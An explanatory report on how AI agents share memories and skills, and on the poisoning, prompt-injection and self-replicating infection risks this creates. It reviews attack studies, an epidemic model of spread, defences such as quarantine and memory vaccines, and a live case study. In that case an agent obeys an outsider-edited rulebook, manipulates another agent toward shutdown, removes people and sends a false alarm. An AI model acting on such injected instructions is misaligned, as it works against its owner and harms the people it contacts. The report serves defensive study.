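# Trust and poisoning risks when AI agents share what they have learned

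## What agents share and why the receiver must trust it

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, files and messages, using the result of each step to choose the next. In most systems, the model itself retains nothing when a session ends. Anything the agent seems to have learned is text that a program saved and gives to the model again in a later session. Because text is easy to copy, one agent can use another's lessons, and during 2026 large numbers of agents began to exchange them. This spares agents from solving the same problem twice, but it also lets mistakes spread as widely as good advice and gives anyone who can write into the shared text some influence over other people's agents.

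### What an agent carries between sessions

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer, is a convenient example because it keeps most of what it knows in plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what is saved to disk. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists the files, which are kept in a folder called the workspace. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries. Both load at the start of every session. MEMORY.md holds durable facts, preferences and decisions, and should load only in the user's main private session, never in a group chat. The agent also keeps daily notes, with one file per date. Notes for today and yesterday load when the user opens a fresh session, and the agent finds older ones by searching. Another folder contains skills, and transcripts of past sessions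 are stored in a database outside the workspace.

Memory is text an agent stores and reads back in later sessions, so MEMORY.md and the daily notes both count. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. SOUL.md is a persistent prompt file, meaning that the agent can edit it and its text loads into the agent's instructions at every start. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* says the file "carries real weight" for that reason. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* invites the agent to keep rewriting the file and asks it to tell the user about any change. That request is in the same file, so an edit could remove it.

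Promotion is the step at which observed experience becomes trusted memory, a skill or shared knowledge. An OpenClaw agent does this from time to time by distilling its daily notes into MEMORY.md. An optional process called dreaming, which is off by default, promotes a note only if it scores high enough and has been recalled often enough by sufficiently varied searches. Frequent recall is decent evidence that a note is useful, but not that it is true.

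### What agents hand on, and what it is worth

An agent can pass on almost anything it holds. It can send a message, leave a file, copy out its memories and skills, or hand over a whole trajectory, which is the record of one session's task, actions, tool results and outcome. Some systems share knowledge units, which are short lessons kept in a shared store, each with its source and the confirmations it has received. An agent's files can also move between products. Nous Research's migration tool for its Hermes agent imports an OpenClaw user's SOUL.md, converts MEMORY.md into Hermes memories and copies the skills.

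Agents have also posted skills, workflows, memory layouts and security advice for each other to adopt. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, a month-long study of social platforms built for agents. The largest, Moltbook, had about 168,000 registered accounts at the time. When one agent published a warning about a prompt injection weakness it had found in a shared skill, another built and shared a tool for checking skills within a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that humans may have written some of the posts, and they offer their observations as a source of research questions. Other projects automate the exchange. SkillClaw distils shared skills from many users' sessions, and cq is a public store of lessons for agents.

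*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit in a controlled setting. Its system, ShareMem, gives each user their own agent. Every agent keeps its user's preferences in a private store and its experiences, meaning procedures with the personal details removed, in a separate one. For example, an agent can share a coding procedure with colleagues without sharing its user's preferred naming style. A language model first works each new experience into the user's own collection, and only the edits it accepts there go on to the shared collection. For each task, an agent retrieves up to five experiences in total from the two collections, but it looks up preferences only in its own user's store.

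Hu and colleagues tried this on 252 web navigation tasks spread over 20 simulated users. They gave each website's training examples to one user and its test tasks to another, so an agent could learn about a site only through sharing. ShareMem raised the percentage of steps completed correctly on all four models tested, by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over agents that had only their own user's memory. The largest gain was with Qwen 3.6-27B, from 43.06% to 47.16%.

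That arrangement favours sharing about as much as any could. When Hu and colleagues distributed the same tasks so that nearly every user already had experience of the site, the gain vanished (−0.13 points). Replacing the reference demonstrations with recordings of agents' own, less reliable attempts lowered ShareMem's score by 5.90 points, against 1.53 for agents with only local memory. The difference between those losses is roughly the size of the best gain from sharing. The isolated agents had no experience of the site to corrupt, so their smaller loss does not show that they are more robust. But the difference suggests that bad experience does the most harm when it is most relevant to the task, and sharing is what gives agents such relevant experience.

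Stricter filtering also hurt some agents' performance. Hu and colleagues tested agents that started with empty memories and learned only from attempts that passed a success threshold. Raising the threshold from half the steps to nearly all of them left agents with less to learn from, and agents with only local memory lost about 2.6 points.

### The path of one item

Suppose an agent is installing software on a company network and a download fails. A forum post suggests turning off the certificate check, which confirms that the computer has reached the real server. The agent tries this, the download succeeds, and the agent saves a note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a note into writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing and removal, and the note loses something at nearly every stage.

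The idea came from an unknown forum user, but the agent recorded it in its own words, so a later reader can't tell where it came from. The evidence was one success on one network, which was weak evidence even that the idea worked there, because a download from a fake server would also have succeeded. For Lin and colleagues, the central question at this stage is whether a system authenticates the source before it stores anything, or lets outside text into memory as if the user had endorsed it. In eTAMP, one of the attacks they review, the attacker controls only a web page that the agent comes across in its ordinary work.

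Memory systems compress and merge the notes they store, which can remove any doubt the notes expressed. A note about a failed download may be merged with two others and become a general rule to turn off the certificate check whenever a download fails. This can happen without an attack, because even a summarizer that is authorized to edit notes can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, as Lin and colleagues point out. They cite PASB, an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. When the researchers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

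A second agent, working for somebody else, searches the shared store for help with a download. The search ranks entries by how closely they resemble the query and returns a line of text. Unless the store keeps versions, the receiver cannot tell whether the line was edited after somebody reviewed it. It also cannot tell which contrary notes the search left out.

Lin and colleagues describe work on memory control flow in which a retrieved memory that stood out strongly enough could override the user's explicit instruction and determine which tools the agent ran, in what order and with what inputs. The memory may be written weeks before the agent acts on it, so a filter that inspects one session at a time checks either a harmless-looking note or an odd command, never both together.

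The second agent's download also works, and the agent saves its own note. The store now holds confirmations from two agents, although the second only followed the first. A third reader cannot tell this from the text. Someone could deliberately create the same impression with Sybil identities, which are many accounts run by one party to look like independent sources.

Removing the original at this point achieves little. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Shang and colleagues in which agents distilled new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it, and required a complete record of which skills came from which. Deleting everything derived from a source can also remove a large share of an agent's memories. LinEra, another system in the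 survey, records every source that a model could see while writing a memory, and makes the memory unreadable once a user deletes any of those sources. How much is lost depends on how the memories were written. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns wiped out 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time.

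### Errors, injected instructions and weakened safeguards

The certificate note could do harm even if the forum user meant well, because the lesson might be false or hold only in the place where somebody learned it. ShareMem produced honest errors of this kind without any attacker. In a variant of the system that also showed agents other users' preferences, some agents applied those preferences to the wrong person, despite labels that named the owner and instructions not to do so.

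If the forum user planted the advice for agents to find, the note has carried a prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. The user may have deliberately worded the advice so that it survives summarizing and turns up in the right searches.

Whatever the forum user intended, agents that follow the note also weaken a safeguard by switching off a check. Even an accurate memory can do harm. A memory that the user approved the deletion of a folder may be correct, but an agent may read it as permission to delete folders in general. That reading breaks a rule set out in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), under which permission granted for a software task does not extend to a financial audit, and consent to share something with one colleague does not cover third parties. The Hermes migration tool also merges the command approvals a user has given in OpenClaw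 into Hermes's own list of allowed commands. This is convenient for users transferring their own settings, but importing a stranger's approvals in the same way would mean accepting the risks that the stranger was willing to take.

A check that catches one of these harms can miss the others. Fact-checking catches the false lesson but lets through the true record of an approval. A scanner for hidden commands isn't designed to catch an honest mistake.

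### Why models mix up data and instructions

Engineers have fixed the same weakness in older technologies. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the telephone network of the mid-twentieth century, which carried voices and control signals on one line, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Engineers fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which mark the user's text as data so that the database engine cannot run it as a command.

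No equivalent exists for language models, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers label the parts and train models to give some labels priority, but the underlying mechanism has no built-in way to distinguish them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking by how a text sounds more than by its label.

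The success rate of attacks that exploit this confusion varies widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives a higher average of 19.6%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 8.4% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 41.9%. The strongest models have improved a good deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan.

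These numbers are encouraging for an agent that reads a hostile web page, but they carry over less well to shared knowledge. Thousands of agents may read the same item, so even a low attack success rate will compromise some of them. Lessons and skills are also meant to be followed, so a model that never confused data with instructions would still have to decide which instructions in a borrowed skill to obey. An agent already treats text in a persistent prompt file as instructions to obey, because that text loads among its own instructions.

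David C advises limiting what a confused model can do. One rule he passes on is that an agent should, while reading a stranger's text, have only the privileges the stranger would have. The rule is sensible for e-mail, but for shared lessons it would be safe and nearly useless, because an agent borrows a lesson to act on it with its own tools.

### Data poisoning and the software supply chain

Poisoning means putting false or harmful material into what a system learns from or looks up. Researchers first studied it in training data, where an attacker slips bad examples into a collection to change the resulting model. *Memory poisoning and secure multi-agent systems* (Torra and Bras-Amorós, 2026) compares the poisoning of agent memory with this older problem, especially in federated learning, where many parties contribute to one model and none can inspect the others' data. Agents that share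 memories also depend on contributors they cannot see, and a small amount of poison can be enough to affect them too. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that Lin and colleagues describe, poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of a store and the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time. A bad memory can act at the next search, whereas bad training data has an effect only after a training run. But bad training data then sits in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can read it, while a person can open a memory file, read the bad entry and delete it, provided no other entries have yet been derived from it.

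In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with a component that many programs include, reaching all their users without attacking them directly. Agents are vulnerable too, because their makers assemble them from existing models, programs and knowledge bases, and skills are one more kind of package to install. Chen and colleagues mention a malicious skill that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials. Much of the established defence also applies to skills, including fixing the version, reviewing it before installation, and comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents that changes when they do. But a skill can also do damage through ordinary prose, and David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. Memories are harder to check by hash because agents routinely summarize and merge them, whereas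 a software package stays the same while people use it. Even a legitimate change to a memory means that it no longer matches the original hash.

### Three protections

Provenance attestation is a verifiable, usually signed, record of who made an item and what they made it from. Torra and Bras-Amorós sketch a knowledge base in which each statement carries a signed hash from the agent that contributed it, so that nobody can alter a statement or forge its origin without being detected. A false statement can still have a valid signature, because the signature shows only who contributed the statement and that it hasn't been changed.

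In a snapshot import, the receiver takes a reviewed copy of another agent's knowledge, and the copy stays fixed until someone reviews it again. A live reference is instead a link or automatic update that lets the source change what the receiver uses. As an example of a snapshot record, *Relic* (2026) lists the version of its frozen package of lessons, a digest of the contents, the source items, the steps taken to tidy them and the time of freezing.

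Quarantine means storing new knowledge separately and not letting an agent act on it until it passes checks. OpenClaw's memory guidance includes a sample note instructing the agent to treat a report from an untrusted source only as evidence until a trusted reviewer confirms it. This kind of quarantine works only as long as the model follows the note. The guidance warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and refers users to approval settings and sandboxing for hard limits.

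## False facts and copied instructions in simulated agent communities

In 2024 and early 2025, before agents exchanged memories and skills in large numbers, four research teams built small artificial communities of agents and measured how far one bad item could spread through them. Their models (Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and others of that generation) are now old, so the percentages below are a poor guide to how current agents behave, but the mechanisms are more relevant today. Later work, including the mind virus experiments and current memory benchmarks, uses agents with files and long-lived memories.

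### How one altered agent persuades the others

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, imagined a platform that hosts agents from many owners and writes all their instructions. An attacker on such a platform cannot give any agent a malicious prompt, but can alter the model behind one agent before it joins. Ju and colleagues first trained the model to prefer long answers full of supporting evidence, whether or not the evidence existed. They then edited its weights so that it gave a wrong answer about one fact. For example, an edited model might answer that Kenny Lofton, a professional baseball player, plays football. The agent then argued for the error in ordinary conversation, so a filter for hidden commands would not have caught it.

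The first stage relies on models' tendency to accept false claims in a prompt, which Ju and colleagues tested separately on single, unaltered models using 1,000 facts from the CounterFact collection. Vicuna 7B gave the false answer 1.5% of the time without any context, 47.7% when the prompt simply asserted that answer, and 87.1% when the prompt also contained evidence the model itself had made up. Evidence written by GPT-4, a much stronger model, raised the figure only to 95.3%, so the small model's own evidence was nearly as effective at misleading it. Gemma 7B gave the false answer 96.0% of the time after a bare assertion.

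These figures measure a model's answers, which may differ from those it would give in a fresh session. Developers train models to use the information in their prompts, and an agent that ignored everything other agents told it could not benefit from shared lessons.

In the main experiment, five agents discussed a fact for three rounds in a chat room where each could read every message, and the altered agent spoke first. By the end, the four unaltered agents gave the false answer to between 38.43% and 50.85% of the CounterFact questions, depending on the model, and to between 22.15% and 43.28% of the questions in a second collection, zsRE. The rate rose with each round. Training the altered agent to supply evidence raised adoption a lot with Vicuna, where the CounterFact rate was 23.13% without it, but added less than four points with LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma.

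When Ju and colleagues reworded the CounterFact questions, the unaltered agents gave false answers less often, between 26.65% and 31.78% of the time, which suggests that they had partly learned a phrase rather than a fact. The altered Vicuna agent gave its planted answer 98.6% of the time when questioned alone but only 62.7% of the time in the group, either because the other agents corrected it or because the long conversation weakened the effect of the edit. Unaltered agents also adopted the false answers less often in larger groups. With Vicuna, the adoption rate was 45.80% when the altered agent talked to one other agent and 28.75% when it talked to nine.

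Speaking order affected how many falsehoods the agents adopted, but the effect of speaking first varied by model. Ju and colleagues suggest that the first speaker sets the context for the others, and Vicuna and Gemma adopted more falsehoods when the altered agent spoke first than when it spoke last. LLaMA 3 did the opposite (38.43% against 49.48%). A random order produced the most false answers with all three models.

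Agents resisted claims that were insulting or harmful as well as false, such as that Lofton was a beggar. Adoption rates for these claims were between 9.78% and 17.98%, and Ju and colleagues attribute this resistance to the models' safety training. However, Vicuna's altered agent gave the toxic CounterFact answers only 24.7% of the time in the group, and the rate among its listeners fell roughly in proportion. Those listeners may have been little more sceptical than before and simply heard the claims less often.

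A platform would have had trouble spotting the altered agent by testing its general ability. On MMLU, a standard exam covering many academic subjects, Vicuna scored 48.50 before the changes and 48.51 after both stages.

### What stays in memory after the conversation

To test whether an altered agent's influence lasts after the others leave the chat room, Ju and colleagues had unaltered agents save the chat histories and look them up later. They cut each conversation into 15 passages, one for each agent in each round, and stored them with passages from about a thousand other conversations. They then asked the agents about the original facts, with the altered agent gone and only the retrieved passages to consult.

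The table gives the share of CounterFact questions that unaltered agents answered falsely.

| Model | In the chat, after three rounds | Later, with one stored passage | Later, with ten stored passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 42.25% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.43% | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 50.85% | 38.5% | 50.7% |

With ten passages, the falsehood was about as effective from storage as it had been in the live discussion. Vicuna and Gemma did worse with ten passages than with one, probably because the extra passages came from the same conversation, in which other agents had by then repeated the claim. Several speakers seemed to agree, although all of them had got the idea from one source. The certificate note in the previous section gained its second confirmation in the same way.

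Ju and colleagues propose "guardian" agents that would check claims against trusted databases, but they did not test any. The agents in their experiments had no tools to check facts, which makes the setting harsher than many real ones.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) examines what happens when a team of agents completes a task and keeps the record as an example of success. During the task, a false statement remains attached to the agent that made it, so the others can challenge it. Once the record is kept as an example, the statement inherits the credibility of the whole result and can become more trusted without anyone having checked it.

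### Instructions that copy themselves

The false facts in the chat room spread by argument, whereas Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied text that spreads because agents obey it. An agent reads a prompt injection in an e-mail, PDF or web page, follows it, and copies it into its message to the next agent. Lee and Tiwari tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, first in a chain of agents with fixed jobs, where only the first agent read outside documents.

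Copying made the most difference when agents saw little of one another's messages. If every agent could read the full history, an ordinary injection often reached the later agents. If each agent saw only part of the history, an ordinary injection rarely got past the second agent, while one that copied itself continued down the chain. The copying version's success rate was still about 20% lower than with full sharing, because the attack ended if a single agent failed to pass the text on. Restricting what agents can read therefore gives some protection, but much less against injections that copy themselves.

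GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack. In Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of why attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injected text in 66% of the self-replicating cases, against 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But when GPT-4o obeyed, it copied the text and carried out the harmful task more accurately, and the attack succeeded more often against it overall.

Lee and Tiwari also built towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs, with one agent compromised at the start. The text reached everyone in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and everyone in the largest, which had five times as many agents, by about turn 10.7. The growth was logistic. At first, nearly every agent that an infected one meets is uninfected, so the number of infected agents multiplies. Later, infected agents mostly meet each other, and the spread slows.

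This happened only because the agents had also become more likely to recall the text. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and an importance score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigned. GPT-4o gave the basic version of the infectious text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns because agents recalled other memories instead. A second version included an instruction to the scoring model, which then gave it a 10. Each recall also renewed the text's recency score, making another recall more likely. The weakness was that the scoring model could follow instructions in the text it was scoring. ShareMem's editing step, in which a language model decides which experiences to accept, could have the same weakness.

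### Why a label was not enough

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari proposed LLM tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver can tell it from a user's request. On its own, this reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. Agents in a team have good reason to act on one another's messages, and the tag doesn't stop the receiver from obeying them. Ye and colleagues later found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label, which may explain part of the failure.

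Another technique, marking, adds a special symbol to distinguish agents' text from the user's. It stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari had adapted the attack to it. Marking and tagging together stopped all the attacks they tried. When tagging was combined with an explicit instruction to protect the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded, and when it was combined with a repetition of that request, 16% did.

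Combining the measures clearly helped, but the drop from 76% to zero is weak evidence of how they would perform against an attacker who adapts again. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones can get past defences of this kind. Tagging looked almost worthless alone but was valuable in combination, which is a reason to test a label as part of a whole system.

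### Infection and recovery rates

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had earlier worked out, in *Agent Smith*, when an infection of this sort grows and when it disappears. Their agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that processes both images and text, and each kept an album of recent pictures. In every round, half of the agents each chose a picture from their album and sent it with a question to a randomly assigned partner from the other half. The partner answered and saved the picture. The attacker altered one picture almost imperceptibly so that the album search tended to select it and the model, when given the picture, tended to produce a harmful sentence the attacker had chosen.

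Three numbers describe the spread. The infection rate, β, is the chance that an agent carrying the picture passes it to a clean partner when asking a question. The recovery rate, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, which happens when newer pictures push it out of the album. The third, α, is the chance that a carrier shows symptoms by producing the harmful sentence. If c is the share of agents carrying the picture, then c changes over time according to

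dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. The probability that a random pair consists of a carrier asking and a clean agent answering is c(1 − c), and the carrier passes the picture on in a fraction β of such pairs. The term is divided by two because there is one pair for every two agents. The second term counts recoveries.

Each carrier recovers with probability γ per round. When carriers are rare, almost every partner is uninfected, so each carrier infects about β/2 agents per round. The spread therefore dies out if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few there were at the start.

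Gu and colleagues give an example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. The picture spreads because β is greater than 2γ, which is 0.2. In a very large population, 100 carriers infect about 40 more agents in the next round while 10 recover, leaving 130 carriers. If one agent in a thousand has the picture at the start, half have it after about 24 rounds, and the share levels off at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. At that level, if α is 0.95, 71.25% of all agents both carry the picture and show symptoms at any one time.

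A filter that blocks most attempts can slow an infection without ending it. If a defence halves the infection rate β to 0.4, for example, β is still above the threshold of 0.2, and half of the agents end up as carriers. To stop the spread, the defence would have to lower β to 0.2, or leave β alone and raise γ to 0.4.

The simulations behaved much as the equation predicts. In groups of 256 agents, nearly all were infected within 24 rounds. In a run with one million agents, nearly all were infected before round 32, but Gu and colleagues had placed the picture in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. Starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds under ideal conditions for the attacker (β = 1 and γ = 0), because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the population.

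Forgetting slowed the spread. In one setting, 88.91% of agents with albums of ten pictures were showing symptoms in round 16, compared with 56.09% of those with albums of two. Agents that keep useful lessons indefinitely lose this protection. If nothing ever removes a bad memory, γ is zero and, in this model, any infection rate above zero lets it spread. In some of the failed attacks, the picture kept circulating although its carriers mostly stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. A monitor that checked only the agents' output would have missed those carriers.

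The model of spread assumes that agents meet randomly in pairs and that rates are constant. In a public store, however, one entry can reach every reader without passing through a chain of agents. The attack required detailed knowledge of the agents' AI model and of the album search. Ordinary written instructions, tried as a comparison, infected none of the agents.

Gu and colleagues left the design of a practical defence open. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one in which a few defended agents watch for suspicious replies, then create a harmless picture that ranks above the infected one in album searches, and other agents pass it around. With about 3% of agents defended, over 95% of the infected agents recovered, but around 90% of the population had been infected at some point. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this defence can also make conversations monotonous, because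 agents keep choosing the same pictures.

In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) object to the cure for this reason and have each agent clean its own album instead. The agent simulates future conversations in several different roles. If it keeps selecting the same picture and its replies become unusually alike, it removes recent additions or runs a binary search of the album to find the cause. This reduced the highest share of agents ever infected from over 95% to below 5.47%, without spreading anything new through the community.

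### False memories as a vaccine

A defence can also make agents less useful to each other, which none of the results so far would show. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both this loss and the protection gained, using a simulated laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had begun a normal research task, one of them received a malicious instruction intended to make the team destroy the laboratory. The agents usually passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter for exact copies would have missed it most of the time.

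Peigné and colleagues compared two protections, each in a passive and an active form. The first was a general safety instruction. Its passive form told agents to beware of suspicious messages, and its active form also told them to counteract their spread. The second was a memory vaccine, an invented episode placed at the start of an agent's history in which the agent received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive form the agent only refused the request, and in the active form it also warned its colleagues. The invented episodes were unrelated to the attack under test; one involved a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

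To measure cooperation, the researchers gave individual agents requests that were odd but harmless and counted how many they accepted. These are the averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o:

| Defence | Runs in which the laboratory survived | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
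| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions caused the loss of cooperation. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation on average, so *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents them as better than instructions at preserving both safety and helpfulness. The difference was largest with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Under the active instruction, the laboratory survived every run, but the agents' acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%, a drop that a test of security alone would not have shown. With the active vaccine, the laboratory survived 94.4% of runs and the agents accepted 92.2% of the requests.

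The vaccine's lead in security is less certain. Each average has a standard error of two or three points, so the active vaccine's 90.0% is hard to distinguish from the 87.8% for active instructions. Results also varied by model. The passive vaccine did not improve GPT-4o mini's score, which stayed at 50.0%, while the active one raised it to 86.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 86.1% to 80.6% with the active vaccine, but with 36 runs in each condition, that difference could be chance. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough proxy for cooperation, since Peigné and colleagues did not measure whether vaccinated teams finished their research better or worse.

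A vaccine of this kind also depends on the weakness that memory poisoning exploits, which is that an agent treats events invented by anyone with write access as its own experience. A memory store that accepted only records of real events would exclude the vaccine, so making an exception would require a way to decide who may write false memories to protect an agent.

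## Agents that taught one another in a live laboratory

The communities in the previous section were simulated, but in February 2026 researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere gave agents real e-mail accounts and computers, then invited colleagues to use and attack the agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 cases from this work. In some, one agent taught another something useful or warned it of a danger, but in others an agent just as readily passed on a false alarm or an outsider's instructions.

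### Six agents and twenty researchers

The researchers ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on Discord, a group chat service. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. Each agent had an e-mail account, unrestricted access to its machine's command line and permission to edit every file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Each also had an owner, who set it up and administered it. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the systems.

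The agents did less on their own than this arrangement might suggest. People initiated most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software upgrade on 10 February, and the agents' memory between sessions was unreliable.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, and one example of each is enough to show this. They did not estimate failure rates or record every unsuccessful attempt. A refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe, since several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

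The study also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one operator or a mutually trusting team per gateway, the program that connects agents to their messages and tools. It warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Cases in which an agent simply obeyed a stranger on Discord therefore have little bearing on a personal assistant that only its owner can message. Cases about what agents did with information after accepting it apply more widely, because even a well-configured agent takes in information from web pages and other agents.

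### A download lesson that failed on another machine

Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers from the preprint server arXiv, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Doug sent a command that had worked on its own machine. Mira ran it and received a file of only 1.9 KB, suspiciously small for a paper. Mira opened the file and found a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The paper's summary page led to another CAPTCHA. Mira's machine also lacked a browser, unlike Doug's.

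Doug's advice had worked for Doug, which had downloaded the same paper earlier that day without meeting a CAPTCHA. Doug didn't know why, and suggested that it had been lucky or that arXiv had not yet flagged its machine. The advice depended on a condition that Doug had never had reason to notice.

After hearing what had gone wrong, Doug suggested that Mira ask their owner for the file, try a second arXiv address that sometimes worked, or use a browser to get through the CAPTCHA. Doug also described its own browser installation and sent a configuration script. The second address worked.

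Mira found the problem by inspecting the file. The command had run and left a file on the disk, so an agent that looked only for an error message could have recorded a success and given the lesson a false second confirmation. Mira could also tell Doug what had failed and get better advice. An agent that finds a line in a shared store usually can't question whoever wrote it, so the line would have to include what kind of machine the command worked on and how to recognise a correct result.

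This was one lesson, and Shapira and colleagues did not test whether Mira would have found the second address alone. One of Doug's tips was also a way to get past a barrier against bots. On the project's website, Shapira (2026) lists the case among the agents' safety behaviours, but that label fits the careful troubleshooting better than the tip.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

Negev Taglicht, a researcher who did not own Ash, suggested that the two of them write a "constitution" for running Ash's Discord server. They kept it in a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing text, and Taglicht could edit it. Ash saved the link in its memory file, so it would get any later edits when it opened the link.

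Taglicht then added "holidays", which were days with their own rules of conduct. On one, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it could send professional e-mails on request without asking permission. On a third, it was to talk to different people in different styles, such as pirate jargon. Taglicht also added a list of banned members with alleged reasons for each ban.

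When Taglicht told Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. Its response depended on both what a rule demanded and how it was worded. After a refusal, Taglicht reworded the document, sometimes using Ash's stated objection, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash sent Flux manipulative e-mails intended to make Flux shut down, and it removed several people from the server, including the paper's first author, Natalie Shapira. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained it, although neither Taglicht nor the document had told it to.

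In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues wrote that Ash "readily complied" and did not mention the refusals. Ash appears better at judging individual instructions in the later account, but the risk is much the same, because an attacker who controls the document can keep trying. If an agent refuses 95% of such instructions and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. An attacker who learns from the refusals should succeed sooner.

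Checking Ash's memory file for changes would not have revealed the edits, because the link stayed the same. OpenClaw's security guidance is to treat skill folders as trusted code and restrict who can modify them, but Ash's owner could not restrict who edited a page that belonged to somebody else. Shapira argues that an agent will trust a document at an address a user controls, however capable its model is. This seems too strong, since Ash refused some of the rules and a better model might refuse more. But even an excellent model needs an earlier version for comparison to tell whether a document has changed since the model agreed to it. A fixed copy of the agreed text would have kept out all the later edits.

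When Ash shared the link, Jarvis got the same live reference, so a single edit could now reach both agents. This made the link more flexible than the self-copying text in Lee and Tiwari's experiments, which the attacker had to finish before releasing. Shapira and colleagues say that Ash had in effect extended the attacker's control to a second agent. They base this on Ash sharing the link, and do not describe Jarvis obeying any of the rules.

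### Refusing one false alarm and sending another

The day before Taglicht proposed the constitution, another researcher had tried and failed to use Ash to spread instructions to other agents. The researcher asked Ash to post a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. The notice contained encoded text telling agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false report of data loss. Ash decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused to post it. Ash kept refusing through more than 14 variations, including when the researcher put the instructions in a picture or imitated system settings and administrator tags.

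That is a good result for an agent with so much freedom. Still, an agent that gave in to 19% of independent attempts would resist 14 in a row about one time in twenty.

Ash sent a false alarm on 19 February, after the study's main two weeks had ended. Natalie Shapira impersonated Ash's owner, claimed that a person with an invented name was trying to harm him and others, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash e-mailed its contacts and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, but the post failed because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants asked Shapira about the message. According to the study's index of session logs, Ash contacted at least 52 agents.

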